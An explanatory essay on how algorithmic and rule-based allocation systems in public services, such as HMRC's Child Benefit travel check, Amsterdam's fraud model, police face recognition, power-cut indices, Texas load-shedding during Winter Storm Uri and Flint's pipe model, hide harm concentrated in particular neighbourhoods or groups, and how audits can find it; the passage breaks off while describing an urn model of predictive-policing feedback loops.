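# How algorithms in public services harm particular neighbourhoods and groups, and how audits find it

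## How a good overall figure can hide harm to one neighbourhood or group

An allocation system is any rule, statistical model or artificial intelligence (AI) system that decides, or helps officials decide, who receives a public service, a check or a sanction. Public bodies use these systems because they rarely have enough patrols, homes, repair crews or inspectors to go round. The systems are common. *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia*, a report by the US privacy research group EPIC, counted at least 29 in Washington, D.C.'s public services.

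The company Geolitica sent police in Plainfield, New Jersey, daily predictions of where and when crimes were likely, based on past crime reports. New York City scores people at risk of homelessness on their use of health care, their psychiatric assessments and their contacts with public services. The score helps decide who gets priority for a limited stock of supportive and subsidised apartments (Le and Espinoza, *Building Fairer Futures*, 2024). *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025), a project with the city government of Tallahassee, Florida, reports that the city often restores power after a storm according to how many repair requests each area has sent in. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), matches Child Benefit claims against travel records to find parents who seem to have moved abroad.

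These systems differ greatly in complexity. HMRC's selection rule has three steps: take the people who claim the benefit, keep those whom the travel records show as absent for 12 weeks or longer, and open an enquiry. Rotterdam's welfare fraud model, which Lighthouse Reports (2023) analysed, used 315 inputs and machine learning, meaning that software worked out the scoring from past cases. By 2026 these systems also included tools built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

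Simple rules have done some of the worst damage. When HMRC scaled up its travel check in 2025, it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants as it opened the enquiries. About 14,400 of them were eligible, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). In Spain, the transparency organisation Civio showed in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) that BOSCO, a government program that decides who gets a discount on their electricity bill, refused it to people who were entitled to it.

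### What operators report

Operators usually sum up such a system in an overall figure, a single number for everyone it covers. For predictions and investigations, this is often a hit rate, the share of flags that prove right. Hit rates can be very low. The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 of the Plainfield predictions and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime later reported to police. For recognition software, the figure is some form of accuracy. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of British police face recognition reports that the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches, provided the person was in the database. Electricity companies report the average minutes a customer spent without power, and fraud teams report amounts of money.

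Public bodies prefer a single figure because officials can put it in a budget and compare it with last year's, another programme's or a target, without knowing where the affected people live or which group they belong to. HMRC's travel check went through its approvals on the strength of overall figures like this. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports that in the 2024 pilot HMRC judged 61% of the claims it investigated ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. HMRC also forecast savings of £14 for every £1 spent, when the government usually expects at least £3.

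The measures a public body tracks also determine what its managers notice. During the rollout, HMRC tracked compliant claims, non-compliant claims and losses prevented, but did not directly measure claimants' experiences. Managers learned of the trouble largely from phone calls. Weekly calls rose from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September 2025 to 13% a month later.

Besides distracting officials, a financial target can give them a reason to penalise people wrongly. The Dutch tax authority's childcare benefit investigators had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of the operation. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), this gave them a reason to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

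### How an average absorbs a cluster

Suppose a city has 100 districts of 1,000 households each, and an allocation system picks households for investigation. A wrongful flag, or false positive, is a person or place the system selects when nothing is wrong. The system wrongly flags 2% of households in 95 districts and 12% in the other five. The city then replaces it with a system presented as an improvement.

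| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of wrongful flags in 95 districts | 2% | 1.5% |
| Wrongly flagged households there | 1,900 | 1,425 |
| Rate of wrongful flags in five districts | 12% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged households there | 600 | 1,000 |
| Overall rate | 2.5% | 2.425% |
| Five districts' part of all wrongful flags | 24% | 41% |

After the change, the overall rate of harm fell, but the share of victims living in just 5% of the homes rose from 24% to 41%. Investigators visited one in five households in those districts for no reason. A manager who watched only the overall rate would report progress, and the figure would be correct. This is clustered harm, meaning harm whose rate is much higher in some places or groups than in the rest of the population served.

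The general formula is a weighted sum. If group *g* makes up a fraction *w* of the population and has a local rate *r*, the overall rate *R* is

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ, where the weights add up to 1.

When one group's rate changes, the overall rate *R* changes by that amount times the group's weight, *w*. The five districts have a weight of 0.05, so their rise of 8 percentage points adds 0.4 points to *R*. The fall of half a point everywhere else subtracts 0.475 points, so *R* falls slightly. In general, a fall of *w*/(1 − *w*) points among everyone else cancels a one-point rise in a small group's rate. With a weight of 0.05, that fall is about a nineteenth of a point.

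The formula also means that no group's rate can exceed *R*/*w*, but this limit is very loose for a small group. The overall rate could be 2.425% even if the system wrongly flagged 48.5% of households in the five districts and none elsewhere. For a single district with 1% of the homes, the formula sets no limit, because wrongly flagging every household there would add only one percentage point to the overall rate.

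HMRC's overall figure also hides a regional difference. By late July 2026, Marks reported, HMRC had closed about 23,700 of its enquiries and confirmed some 61% of the people concerned as eligible. In Northern Ireland it had confirmed 744 of 826, or 90%. But Northern Ireland supplied only 3.5% of the closed cases, so leaving it out lowers the overall share by only one point, to about 60%. The pilot had already shown a high error rate there. The Detail, a Belfast news site, obtained the pilot figures by place for *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. The travel data had marked 129 Northern Ireland families as gone, but only 28 had actually left. Across the UK, the data had been wrong for 43% of families. The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted* reports that an internal assessment before the rollout nevertheless rated the risk of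 such errors "remote" and "tolerable".

Averages of time can hide differences between areas, just as averages of error can. *Impact of power outages on the adoption of residential solar photovoltaic* (2025) compared the average customer's outage minutes across Indianapolis substations, each serving roughly 8,600 households. Over ten years, the gap between the best-served and worst-served substations (the 5th and 95th percentiles) grew by 95%, a change that a citywide average could not have shown.

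### Counting right and wrong flags

To find harm that an average can hide, an auditor sorts the people in each group or place into four categories and counts them. True positives are people the system flagged who had the problem, and false positives are people it flagged who didn't. True negatives are people it correctly left unflagged, and false negatives are people who had the problem but were missed. The base rate is the share of everyone in the group, flagged or not, who had the problem.

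The usual measures are ratios of these counts. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of a model meant to pick out welfare applications worth investigating. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
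| False discovery rate: of those flagged, how many wrongly | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share: of everyone in the group, how many wrongly flagged | FP / everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: of those with nothing wrong, how many flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Base rate, as the city's records have it | (TP + FN) / everyone | 47% | 60% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 60% | 58% |

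Accuracy was almost the same for both groups, but the model wrongly flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. Accuracy hides this gap because it combines correct flags with correct clearances. The model caught a larger share of the real problems among non-Dutch applicants but cleared a smaller share of the innocent, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged applicants who had done nothing wrong. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot in general equalise all these measures at once, a conflict that Amsterdam later had to face.

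So an error percentage means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition had a false positive rate of 0.0003% in 2024–25, and that 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were right. The ten wrong alerts are 0.0003% of the millions of faces scanned but about 0.5% of the alerts, which is well over a thousand times as much. Both figures are correct, and neither gives the rate for any one group. In the invented city, the 12% is a false positive share. The 90% for Northern Ireland is a false discovery rate, so it measures how unreliable a flag was there, but not how many families per thousand received one. Calculating that would also require the number of claimants in each region.

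Often the auditor cannot fill in all four counts. Agencies learn the truth mainly about the cases they check, so errors among unchecked cases stay hidden. This problem is known as selective labels. HMRC's pilot started with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, but HMRC then investigated only those flagged using travel data. An auditor can use such records to calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share, but not the number of false negatives. Without that number, the auditor cannot calculate the base rate, the accuracy or, strictly, the false positive rate. The solution is for the agency to check a random control sample of cases, chosen regardless of their score.

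Some checks for bias do not measure errors. Avon and Somerset Police, a force in south-west England, built at least 23 predictive models. When reporters asked for its records, it supplied a screenshot of a "bias check app" that compared the average risk scores of white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, had the auditing firm Eticas review the material, and Eticas replied that monitoring ethnicity in this way does not test for discriminatory outcomes. Groups with the same average score can still be flagged at different rates. For example, if everyone in one group scores 40, and in another group half score 10 and half score 70, both groups average 40. A cut-off at 60 then flags nobody in the first group and half of the second.

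### Four ways harm concentrates

Clusters of harm usually arise without a prejudiced official or code that mentions ethnicity. Four mechanisms cause most of them, and one system can contain several.

A **proxy** is a neutral-looking feature that tracks a characteristic protected by discrimination law, such as ethnicity, sex, age or disability. For example, the Dutch student grant agency used the distance to a student's parents' home in choosing whom to check. Leaving out the protected characteristic does not help much, because the proxy carries the same information. None of the 15 features in Amsterdam's model referred to gender or ethnic background, but its designers knew that some might be proxies. Features can also stand in for poverty, which discrimination law may not cover. In Bristol, a model of children's risk of criminal exploitation drew on rent arrears, housing support and free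 school meals. Researchers at Cardiff University had warned in 2018 that variables like these could be proxies for poverty.

**Labels that measure the wrong thing.** A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as an arrest or a confirmed overpayment. It is nearly always a substitute for what the agency cares about. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an algorithm that US health systems used to offer patients extra care. It predicted future cost rather than medical need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. A label closer to need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An accuracy test against the cost records would have found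 little wrong, because the model predicted cost well.

The same thing can happen in housing. Le and Espinoza point out that if an agency records homelessness only when somebody uses a shelter, its data will miss people who avoid shelters because they feel unsafe there. They also describe how Nevada stopped allotting extra school funding by family income and instead used a model that predicted which pupils were at risk of not graduating. The number of pupils who qualified fell from 288,000 to 63,000. People can disagree about which definition was better, but the choice of outcome determined who got the money before anyone could ask about error rates.

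Even a confirmed outcome may be unreliable. HMRC stopped the benefit of people who did not answer its letters, so some of the cases it counted as "ineligible" may be eligible families who never replied. The opposite error is also possible, because from autumn 2025 HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of proof. Both errors could affect the 90% and 61% figures above, though either would have to be very common to close a gap of that size.

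In a feedback loop, a system's decisions create the records it later learns from. Suppose 10% of benefit claims contain a mistake in each of two districts. For some historical reason, inspectors make 300 checks in one district and 100 in the other, and they find 30 mistakes and 10. If the agency divides next year's 400 checks in proportion to the mistakes found, it will repeat the same split every year, and each year's records will seem to confirm the plan. If it gives the first district more than a proportional share, the gap will grow. Patrol data have the same problem, because police record more of what happens where they patrol. A loop can also exclude people from help, because a model that learns from past recipients of assistance will favour people who resemble them.

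Most systems turn a score into a decision at a fixed cut-off. Even when a check has the same error rates in every group, its flags are more often wrong in groups where real problems are rarer. Suppose a check catches 80% of real problems and wrongly flags 5% of people with nothing wrong. In a group of 1,000 people where 20% have a real problem, it flags 160 rightly and 40 wrongly, so a fifth of the flags are mistakes. In a group of 1,000 where 2% have one, it flags 16 rightly and 49 wrongly, so three quarters of the flags are mistakes.

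A system with a good overall figure often works less well for some groups than for others. British police compare photographs of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody images, and the software lists the images whose similarity score passes a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with photographs of 401 volunteers. To measure false positives, it ran searches for people who were not in the test database, so any match above the threshold was wrong. At a threshold of 0.8, searches produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The average for Black subjects hides a further difference between men (0.4%) and women (9.9%). The people at risk are those with a custody photograph on file, who may be listed as candidates for a crime they had nothing to do with.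 Trained officers review the lists before anyone acts on them, which should catch many errors, but the laboratory did not test how many.

At a threshold of 0.9 the false positives disappeared, but the software found the right person in 91.9% of searches, compared with 99.9% when no threshold applied. Police chiefs faced a similar trade-off in 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias, and that the proportion of searches yielding a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces could all see the number of leads, and they complained that it had fallen. The chiefs reversed the decision the following month. By December 2025 the Home Office had bought a replacement that it said could run without significant differences between groups.

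A threshold can also fail because the records are worse in one place. Families in Northern Ireland often fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, then drive across a land border that has no passport checks, so the travel data showed a departure but no return. The 12-week rule, which worked tolerably for a family in Leeds, therefore flagged a Belfast family after a short holiday. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked for signs of continuing employment in the UK and removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped that step from the start of the rollout because it had only temporary staff for it. Even with the step, some errors would have remained, because payroll records do not cover the self-employed.

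### From disparity to injustice

Unequal rates do not by themselves show that anyone has been wronged, because some allocation systems are meant to favour people in greater need and would fail if they treated everyone equally. California's CalEnviroScreen ranks neighbourhoods by pollution and social disadvantage, and one analysis that Le and Espinoza cite found that a "disadvantaged" designation raised a neighbourhood's funding by 104%. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) describes a similar principle for blackouts, called vertical fairness, under which a plan should give more weight to communities that suffer more from a long power cut.

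Risk can justify a difference too. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) write in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* that flood insurance may fairly cost more where heavy rain is common than in a desert. They treat a lower credit score for living in a poor neighbourhood differently, because the address then stands in for economic disadvantage. They also simulated cities in which the decisions were fair by construction but outcomes clustered for legitimate local reasons. An audit that didn't account for this clustering wrongly flagged 15.9% of these systems as unfair, when the rate should have been about 5%.

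An auditor who finds a cluster therefore has to explain it. Need or risk may really differ, in which case the auditor should look for evidence other than the system's own flags. Alternatively, the records or the rule may be at fault. Northern Ireland is a fairly clear example of faulty records. The missing border records account for much of the excess, and HMRC has since excluded claimants whose recorded exit was to the Republic of Ireland. A court would have to decide whether the original scheme was also unlawful discrimination, as a legal advice charity in Belfast suggested it might be.

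A higher base rate may be a good reason to check more people in a district, but it will usually mean more wrongful flags there as well. Statistics cannot settle how much of that burden innocent residents should carry for their neighbours' mistakes. The answer depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. HMRC had expected a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families, but many lost the payment at once and received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. Since March 2026, claimants have had a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension, so a wrongful flag is still a nuisance but does a family much less harm.

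A system can still do harm when an audit finds no cluster. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that a statistically balanced system can still serve a punitive welfare policy, and an audit that starts after the agency has fixed the objective will not question that objective. Jafta and colleagues want regulators to state, before anyone looks at the outcomes, which people count as comparable and how much variation between places is legitimate. If those choices were made afterwards, the auditor or the agency could make them in whatever way produced the verdict it preferred.

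## Choosing what to count: power cuts, water pipes and bill discounts

Before an auditor can compare groups, somebody has to decide which harm to count. Electricity companies settled this long ago in an engineering standard, IEEE 1366, and most of them report the same averages to their regulators. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission (2024) wrote the two main definitions into its reporting rule:

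SAIDI = total customer minutes of interruption ÷ total customers served

SAIFI = total number of customers interrupted ÷ total customers served

SAIDI (System Average Interruption Duration Index) is the number of minutes the average customer spent without power, usually over a year. SAIFI (System Average Interruption Frequency Index) is the number of cuts the average customer had, ignoring those of five minutes or less. Dividing SAIDI by SAIFI gives CAIDI (Customer Average Interruption Duration Index), the average time to restore power. CAIDI is a poor guide on its own because it can rise when service improves. If a company reduces cuts from two per customer to one, and minutes without power from 200 to 150, CAIDI rises from 100 minutes to 150.

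The same standard defines two tail measures, which count the customers with the worst service. CEMI (Customers Experiencing Multiple Interruptions) is the share of customers who had more than a set number of power cuts. CELID (Customers Experiencing Long Interruption Durations) is the share who were without power for at least a set time. About fifteen US jurisdictions now require companies to report one or both, according to *Customer-Focused Reliability Metrics* (Small, 2026).

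Three hypothetical electricity companies each have 100,000 customers. At company A, every customer has one power cut, lasting 117 minutes. At company B, every customer also has one cut, but it lasts 60 minutes for 95,000 of them and 1,200 minutes for the other 5,000. Company C is the same as B, except that the 5,000 lose their 1,200 minutes in ten cuts of two hours each.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
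| SAIDI (minutes) | 117 | 117 | 117 |
| SAIFI (cuts) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Six or more cuts (CEMI) | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| A single cut of 12 hours or more (CELID) | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 12 hours or more in total (CELID) | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 24 hours or more in total (CELID) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SAIDI is the same for all three companies, although at B and C 5% of customers account for 51% of the lost minutes. The tail measures show the difference between the companies only with the right settings. A 24-hour threshold misses the 5,000 customers completely. New Mexico's rule allows CELID to mean either one long cut or the year's total, and at company C the figure is 5% or zero depending on which is used. A smaller problem is that CEMI is formally defined as "more than" *n* cuts, but some companies and researchers count *n* or more, so two figures labelled CEMI-6 may not be comparable.

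The average also affects where companies spend money. Saving ten minutes for each of the 95,000 customers at company B lowers SAIDI by 9.5 minutes. To achieve the same reduction among the other 5,000, the company would have to save each of them 190 minutes. Small makes this point about thinly populated areas, where a repair may help the people who need it most but barely change the average. A tail measure can shift spending toward customers with the worst service. Florida Power & Light used CEMI with a threshold of three to decide where to install automatic switching equipment, and the share of its customers above the threshold fell from over 5% in 2014 to 3% in 2020.

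### What the indices leave out

A company-wide tail measure shows how many people had bad service but not where they live. The 5% at company B could be scattered across a state or make up one town. To find out, an auditor has to calculate the measure separately for small areas.

Xcel Energy, Minnesota's largest electricity company, publishes figures for each census block group, an area of about 1,250 people on average. Pradhan and Chan (2024), in *Racial and Economic Disparities in Electric Reliability and Service Quality*, analysed the figures for 2017 to 2022. In the average block group, 23 in every 1,000 households had a power cut of 12 hours or more in a year, compared with 682 in the worst block group. Long cuts were more common in poorer areas with more people of colour.

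The same figures can show improvement or decline, depending on whether an auditor counts frequent cuts or long ones. Between 2017–2019 and 2020–2022, the number of households with six or more cuts a year fell by two-thirds, from 23.6 to 8.1 per 1,000, while the number with a cut of 12 hours or more rose fivefold, from 6.4 to 33.0 per 1,000. A regulator tracking only frequent cuts would have missed the rise in long ones.

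Most states also require companies to list their worst circuits, but a circuit's average can also hide customers with long outages. Suppose a circuit at company B has 1,000 customers, of whom 900 lose power for 60 minutes and 100 lose it for 1,200. The circuit's average is 174 minutes. New Mexico lists circuits only from four times the company's average, which here would be 468 minutes, so this circuit would not appear. California's utilities regulator, the CPUC (2026), has ordered companies to supply finer geographic data, partly to find out whether disadvantaged communities get worse service.

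Companies often report reliability without "major event days", when total outage time is far above normal, so some of the worst power cuts never enter the headline figures. The threshold is based on five years of daily records and catches roughly the worst 0.63% of days. Excluding these days makes sense for judging routine maintenance, because one hurricane could hide the effect of a year's work, but it also leaves out much of what customers went through. EIA's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State*, a table from the US government's energy statistics agency, puts New England's average outage time per customer (SAIDI) for 2024 at 419.6 minutes with major events and 112.3 without. The Massachusetts Grid Modernization Advisory Council (2025) adds that reliability figures generally leave out cuts caused by failures of power plants and long-distance lines.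 A blackout that starts with power plants failing during a storm can therefore be excluded for both reasons.

The indices measure failures of supply, so they leave out disconnections for unpaid bills, although the effect on the household is much the same. Indiana University's *A lack of data hampers efforts to fix racial disparities* (2024) reports that Xcel's customers in communities of colour were more than three times as likely to be disconnected as those in mostly white neighbourhoods, even after the Minnesota researchers accounted for income, poverty and home ownership. Xcel attributed the gap to "deeply entrenched economic and social reasons", including the age of the housing, according to MinnPost's *Minnesota advocates push for pause on utility shutoffs* (2024). Xcel may well be right about the causes, and Pradhan and Chan don't claim deliberate bias. But Xcel decides which customers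 with unpaid bills to disconnect, and it has become stricter. Star Tribune's *Xcel is cutting power to Minnesota homes in record numbers* found that the company used to disconnect fewer than 10% of the customers it was entitled to cut off and now disconnects 29%.

### How Texas decided whose power to cut

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri froze power plants across Texas just as people turned up their heating. To stop the grid from collapsing, operators ordered the largest planned power cuts in the state's history. Nearly 4.5 million homes lost power, and at least 246 people died because of the storm. Fixed rules and engineers' lists determined who lost power, without any machine-learning model.

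The grid operator, ERCOT, set the total amount of demand to cut and divided it among the local electricity companies by fixed percentages. According to the list published by S&P Global (2021), Oncor in Dallas had to make 36.01% of any cut and CenterPoint in Houston had to make 24.83%. Each company then chose which feeders to switch off (a feeder is the line that carries power from a substation to a group of streets). ERCOT told the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) that it had no say in that choice.

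The companies meant to rotate the cuts so that everyone took a turn. *Managing Underfrequency Load Shed Obligations and Service to Critical Loads* (2022), a review by NERC, which sets North American grid standards, explains why this failed. Companies had to spare feeders that served hospitals, emergency services and other critical sites. They also normally spared feeders with automatic relays, which disconnect customers within moments as a last resort if the grid becomes unstable. They could rotate the cuts only among the remaining feeders.

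These exemptions lengthen the power cuts for everyone else. If a company must cut a share *s* of demand and exempts a share *e*, then under perfect rotation each remaining feeder is off for a fraction *s*/(1 − *e*) of the time. With a 30% cut and no exemptions, each feeder is off for about seven hours a day. With 40% exempt, the rest are off for 12 hours. With 70% exempt, the rest are off all day and there is no rotation. Some companies exempted more than they needed to. NERC found that feeders with relays carried up to 60% of the remaining demand at some companies, when the safety programme required 25%. ERCOT has since changed its rules so that companies can use the surplus.

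Oncor had planned short rotating cuts, but about 40% of its customers kept their power throughout, many because they happened to share a feeder with a hospital or a 911 call centre. In CBS News' *At Texas Capitol Hearing, Oncor CEO Explains Whose Lights Stayed On*, Oncor's chief executive, Allen Nye, describes waking up to find his own lights on. His house was on such a feeder, although it was nowhere near a critical site, and he had the company cut its power.

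These rules did not consider income or ethnicity, but protected sites can become a proxy for either if they cluster in particular parts of town. D Magazine (2021) reported that most of the critical infrastructure in Dallas lay north of Interstate 30, which left people in older homes in the south of the city more exposed. But the north also had 75% more feeders, and so more demand that could be cut.

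### What researchers saw from phones and satellites

About 17% of households in Harris County, which contains Houston, had no power at any given moment during the main blackout. More than 90% of the county's residents lost power at some point during the storm. The gap between these two figures, both from research on the storm, helps explain why studies of the same county disagree about who suffered most.

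Few researchers could get detailed records from the electricity companies. Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2021) asked for them without success, so in *Community-scale Big Data Reveals Disparate Impacts of the Texas Winter Storm* they used mobile phone activity instead. They reasoned that when the power goes out, routers and phones stop working and people leave. Phone activity almost disappeared in 106 of the county's 786 census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people. Those tracts had a median household income of $40,853, compared with $56,429 across the county. The median Black share of the population was 20% in those tracts and 12% across the county, and the median Hispanic share was 44% compared with 38%.

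The choice of which tracts to compare can change the result. Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, measured how many days phone activity took to recover and found no significant difference between social groups across all tracts. Among tracts where activity had dropped by at least 70%, the poorest quarter took almost three days longer to recover on average. Tracts that were over 80% Hispanic took 2.7 days longer, but that difference could have been due to chance. It is reasonable to look at the worst-hit tracts, but the researchers did so only after the full comparison showed no significant difference, so the result is weaker than if they had chosen that test in advance.

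Satellite images of lights at night avoid the problem of dead phones. Shah (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, compared the brightness of each patch of Texas about 450 metres across with its own history:

*z* = (brightness during the storm − usual brightness) ÷ usual variation

Shah counted a patch as blacked out if *z* was −1.6 or lower, the cut-off that best matched county outage totals. Shah checked the results against sensors in Houston. About 89% of the areas the method marked as blacked out had an outage, but it missed 27% of the areas that had one. It worked badly in counties with fewer than eight people per square mile, so it is of little use for remote ranches and villages.

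Across the state, about 33% of people in the block groups with the largest minority populations lost power, compared with 18–19% in the whitest. Income alone made almost no difference in the raw figures. When Shah considered income and minority share together, the worst-hit places were well-off areas with large minority populations. A critical site in the block group lowered the odds of an outage by 16%, too little to explain the ethnic gap. Much of that gap came from differences between counties, since it shrank when Shah compared block groups within the same county. UMass Amherst had earlier announced that minority areas faced four times the risk, but the range in the finished paper is 1.5 to 3 times.

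Another satellite study found a different pattern in Harris County. *Understanding the disparate impacts of the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared light at about 1 a.m. on 16 February with a normal night. The richest fifth of tracts lost the most light, nearly 13%, and losses did not differ significantly by ethnicity. The losses were strongly clustered geographically, as expected when companies switch off whole feeders. Zhou and colleagues also found that phone data became erratic during the blackout, which is a reason for caution about the two phone studies.

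These results can all be true. A single image shows which districts had no power at one moment, when a wealthy district might have been taking its turn without power. It doesn't show whether a district lost power for an hour or for three days. Recovery time captures the long cuts but depends on phone data, and a statewide comparison includes differences between counties that a study of Houston leaves out. I put most weight on the finding that the cuts were clustered and on the ethnic gap Shah found across the state. The evidence on income is too mixed to support a general claim.

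Results can also reverse from one region to another. After Hurricane Ida struck Louisiana later in 2021, Coleman and colleagues found that on the coast richer postal areas waited slightly longer for power to return, while inland poorer ones did, though neither difference was statistically significant. The more populous inland areas waited 3.5 days longer on average, a clear difference, but on the coast the less populous areas seemed to wait longer. An audit that pooled the two regions could have found no pattern.

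Machine-learning models for this kind of work exist mainly in research. The Tallahassee project predicts how long each repair will take and chooses the order of repairs using reinforcement learning, a method that improves by trial and error. Its reported gains in speed and fairness come from experiments on data, not from use by repair crews after a storm. Companies today mostly use simpler automation, such as relays that trip when the grid's frequency reaches a set level and smart meters that let a company disconnect a home remotely.

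### Flint: when equal treatment finds fewer pipes

Flint, Michigan, had to decide whom to help first. In 2014 the city began drawing water from the Flint River without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead leached from old pipes into the drinking water. Many of the service lines, which connect each house to the water main, were made of lead. The city's records were incomplete and often wrong, so the only sure way to identify a pipe was to dig.

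Jacob Abernethy, Eric Schwartz and colleagues built a model that estimated each home's chance of having a hazardous pipe from details such as its age, value and location, and updated it as crews reported what they found. Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* in 2019 that about 70% of the digs in 2017 had found pipes that needed replacing. In 2018 the city and a new contractor stopped following the model and went block by block. The share fell to about 15%, and families in areas where the model had predicted a lot of lead had to wait.

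Residents had understandable reasons for wanting equal treatment. They saw crews dig up a neighbour's pipe and leave theirs alone, after officials had spent more than a year assuring them that the water was safe. A statistical estimate that their pipe was probably copper gave them little comfort. A dig that found copper was useful to them because it settled the question, but it counts as a failure in the hit rate.

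The model's order was clearly better if the harm is the time people spend drinking water from lead pipes. If the harm also includes not knowing whether their pipes are lead, the city could have followed the model's order while promising every household an eventual inspection. Digging early at some low-scoring homes would also have shown how much lead the model was missing. In 2019 a court-approved agreement required the city to go back to using the model.

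### BOSCO: when the cluster is a legal category

Harm can be concentrated in particular groups without being concentrated in particular neighbourhoods. BOSCO, the Spanish electricity discount program, applies written rules to official records and is not trained on past cases. According to Civio, the people it wrongly refused included some widowed pensioners and some large families.

Civio had built a public calculator to help people check whether they qualified. It then used Spain's transparency law to obtain technical documents and test results for BOSCO, and compared the program's behaviour with the regulations. This kind of comparison works well for a fixed rule, because one well-chosen test case can expose an error that affects everyone in the same legal position.

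If the category is small, such a fault will barely change the overall error rate, just as a fault confined to a small district would. Comparing neighbourhoods may not reveal it either, because widowed pensioners live all over the country, so the auditor has to test each route to eligibility separately.

The documents still did not show how the program implemented the rules. In September 2025, after years of litigation, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the government had to give Civio access to the source code. Auditors can use code to find out why a rule fails, but to count the people affected, they also need records of who applied and what happened to them.

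### A procedure for choosing the measure

An auditor can make these choices in the following order, and should write them down before comparing any groups.

1. Describe the harm as something that happens to a person, such as a night without heating, a month of drinking through a lead pipe or a discount wrongly refused. Check whether the operator's usual figures include it. If they leave out storms, power plant failures or disconnections, ask for those records too.

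2. Find the unit at which the system makes its decision. In Texas this was the feeder, in Flint the individual home and in BOSCO the legal category. Calculate results for that unit, then link it to where people live. Household records are best. If only area data are available, use the smallest areas that still contain enough people, and repeat the test with different boundaries, because these can change the result.

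3. Set the threshold by what people can withstand. For power cuts, that might be how long a medical device's battery lasts or how quickly a house becomes dangerously cold. Test a range around it as well. Small describes a simulated windstorm in which a range of CELID thresholds was more informative than a single one.

4. Decide whether the harm builds up through repetition or comes from one long episode, and measure both if unsure. State whether "six cuts" means six or more, and whether "12 hours" means one cut or the year's total.

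5. Choose the period. One year can make a small area look terrible because of a single fallen tree, while a long average can hide a recent decline. Xcel publishes three-year averages, and New Mexico highlights feeders that exceed its threshold two years running. Reporting each year alongside the longer average guards against both problems.

6. For each group and place, report the number of people harmed, the number served and the rate, next to the overall average. Include places with missing data and say how many people live there, since a blank area on the map may be one where the phones were dead or the satellite could not see.

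## Checking whether records show need or only reporting: policing and city complaints

Once an auditor has chosen which harm to count, the next step is to check whether the records really count it. A police database holds the crimes that somebody told the police about, plus those that officers came across themselves. A city's complaints system holds the potholes and fallen trees that residents took the trouble to report. In both, the number of records from an area is a product of two things:

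expected records = number of incidents × chance that an incident gets recorded

If victims report half of the 200 burglaries in one district and a quarter of the 400 in another, the police have 100 records from each, even though the second district has twice as much burglary. Researchers call this the benchmark problem.

This check has to come before any fairness test, because a fairness test usually compares a system's predictions with the same records. A model that predicts equal burglary in those two districts will look accurate and fair. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses crime data from Baltimore, skips this check. It treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, though it acknowledges that this is untrue, and assumes that people in every neighbourhood are equally likely to report a crime. Its comparisons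 between neighbourhoods therefore cannot reveal harm caused by unequal reporting.

The likely distortion depends on who creates the record. Police find most drug possession by looking for it, so records of these discovered incidents depend on where officers patrol. Burglary records are mostly of reported incidents, which come from victims' calls.

### How patrols create the records that guide them

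Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn of coloured balls to model a police force with one officer and two areas. Red balls stand for area A and black balls for area B, and the mix of colours represents what the force believes about crime. Each day has three steps:

1. The force draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the area of that colour.
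2. It puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

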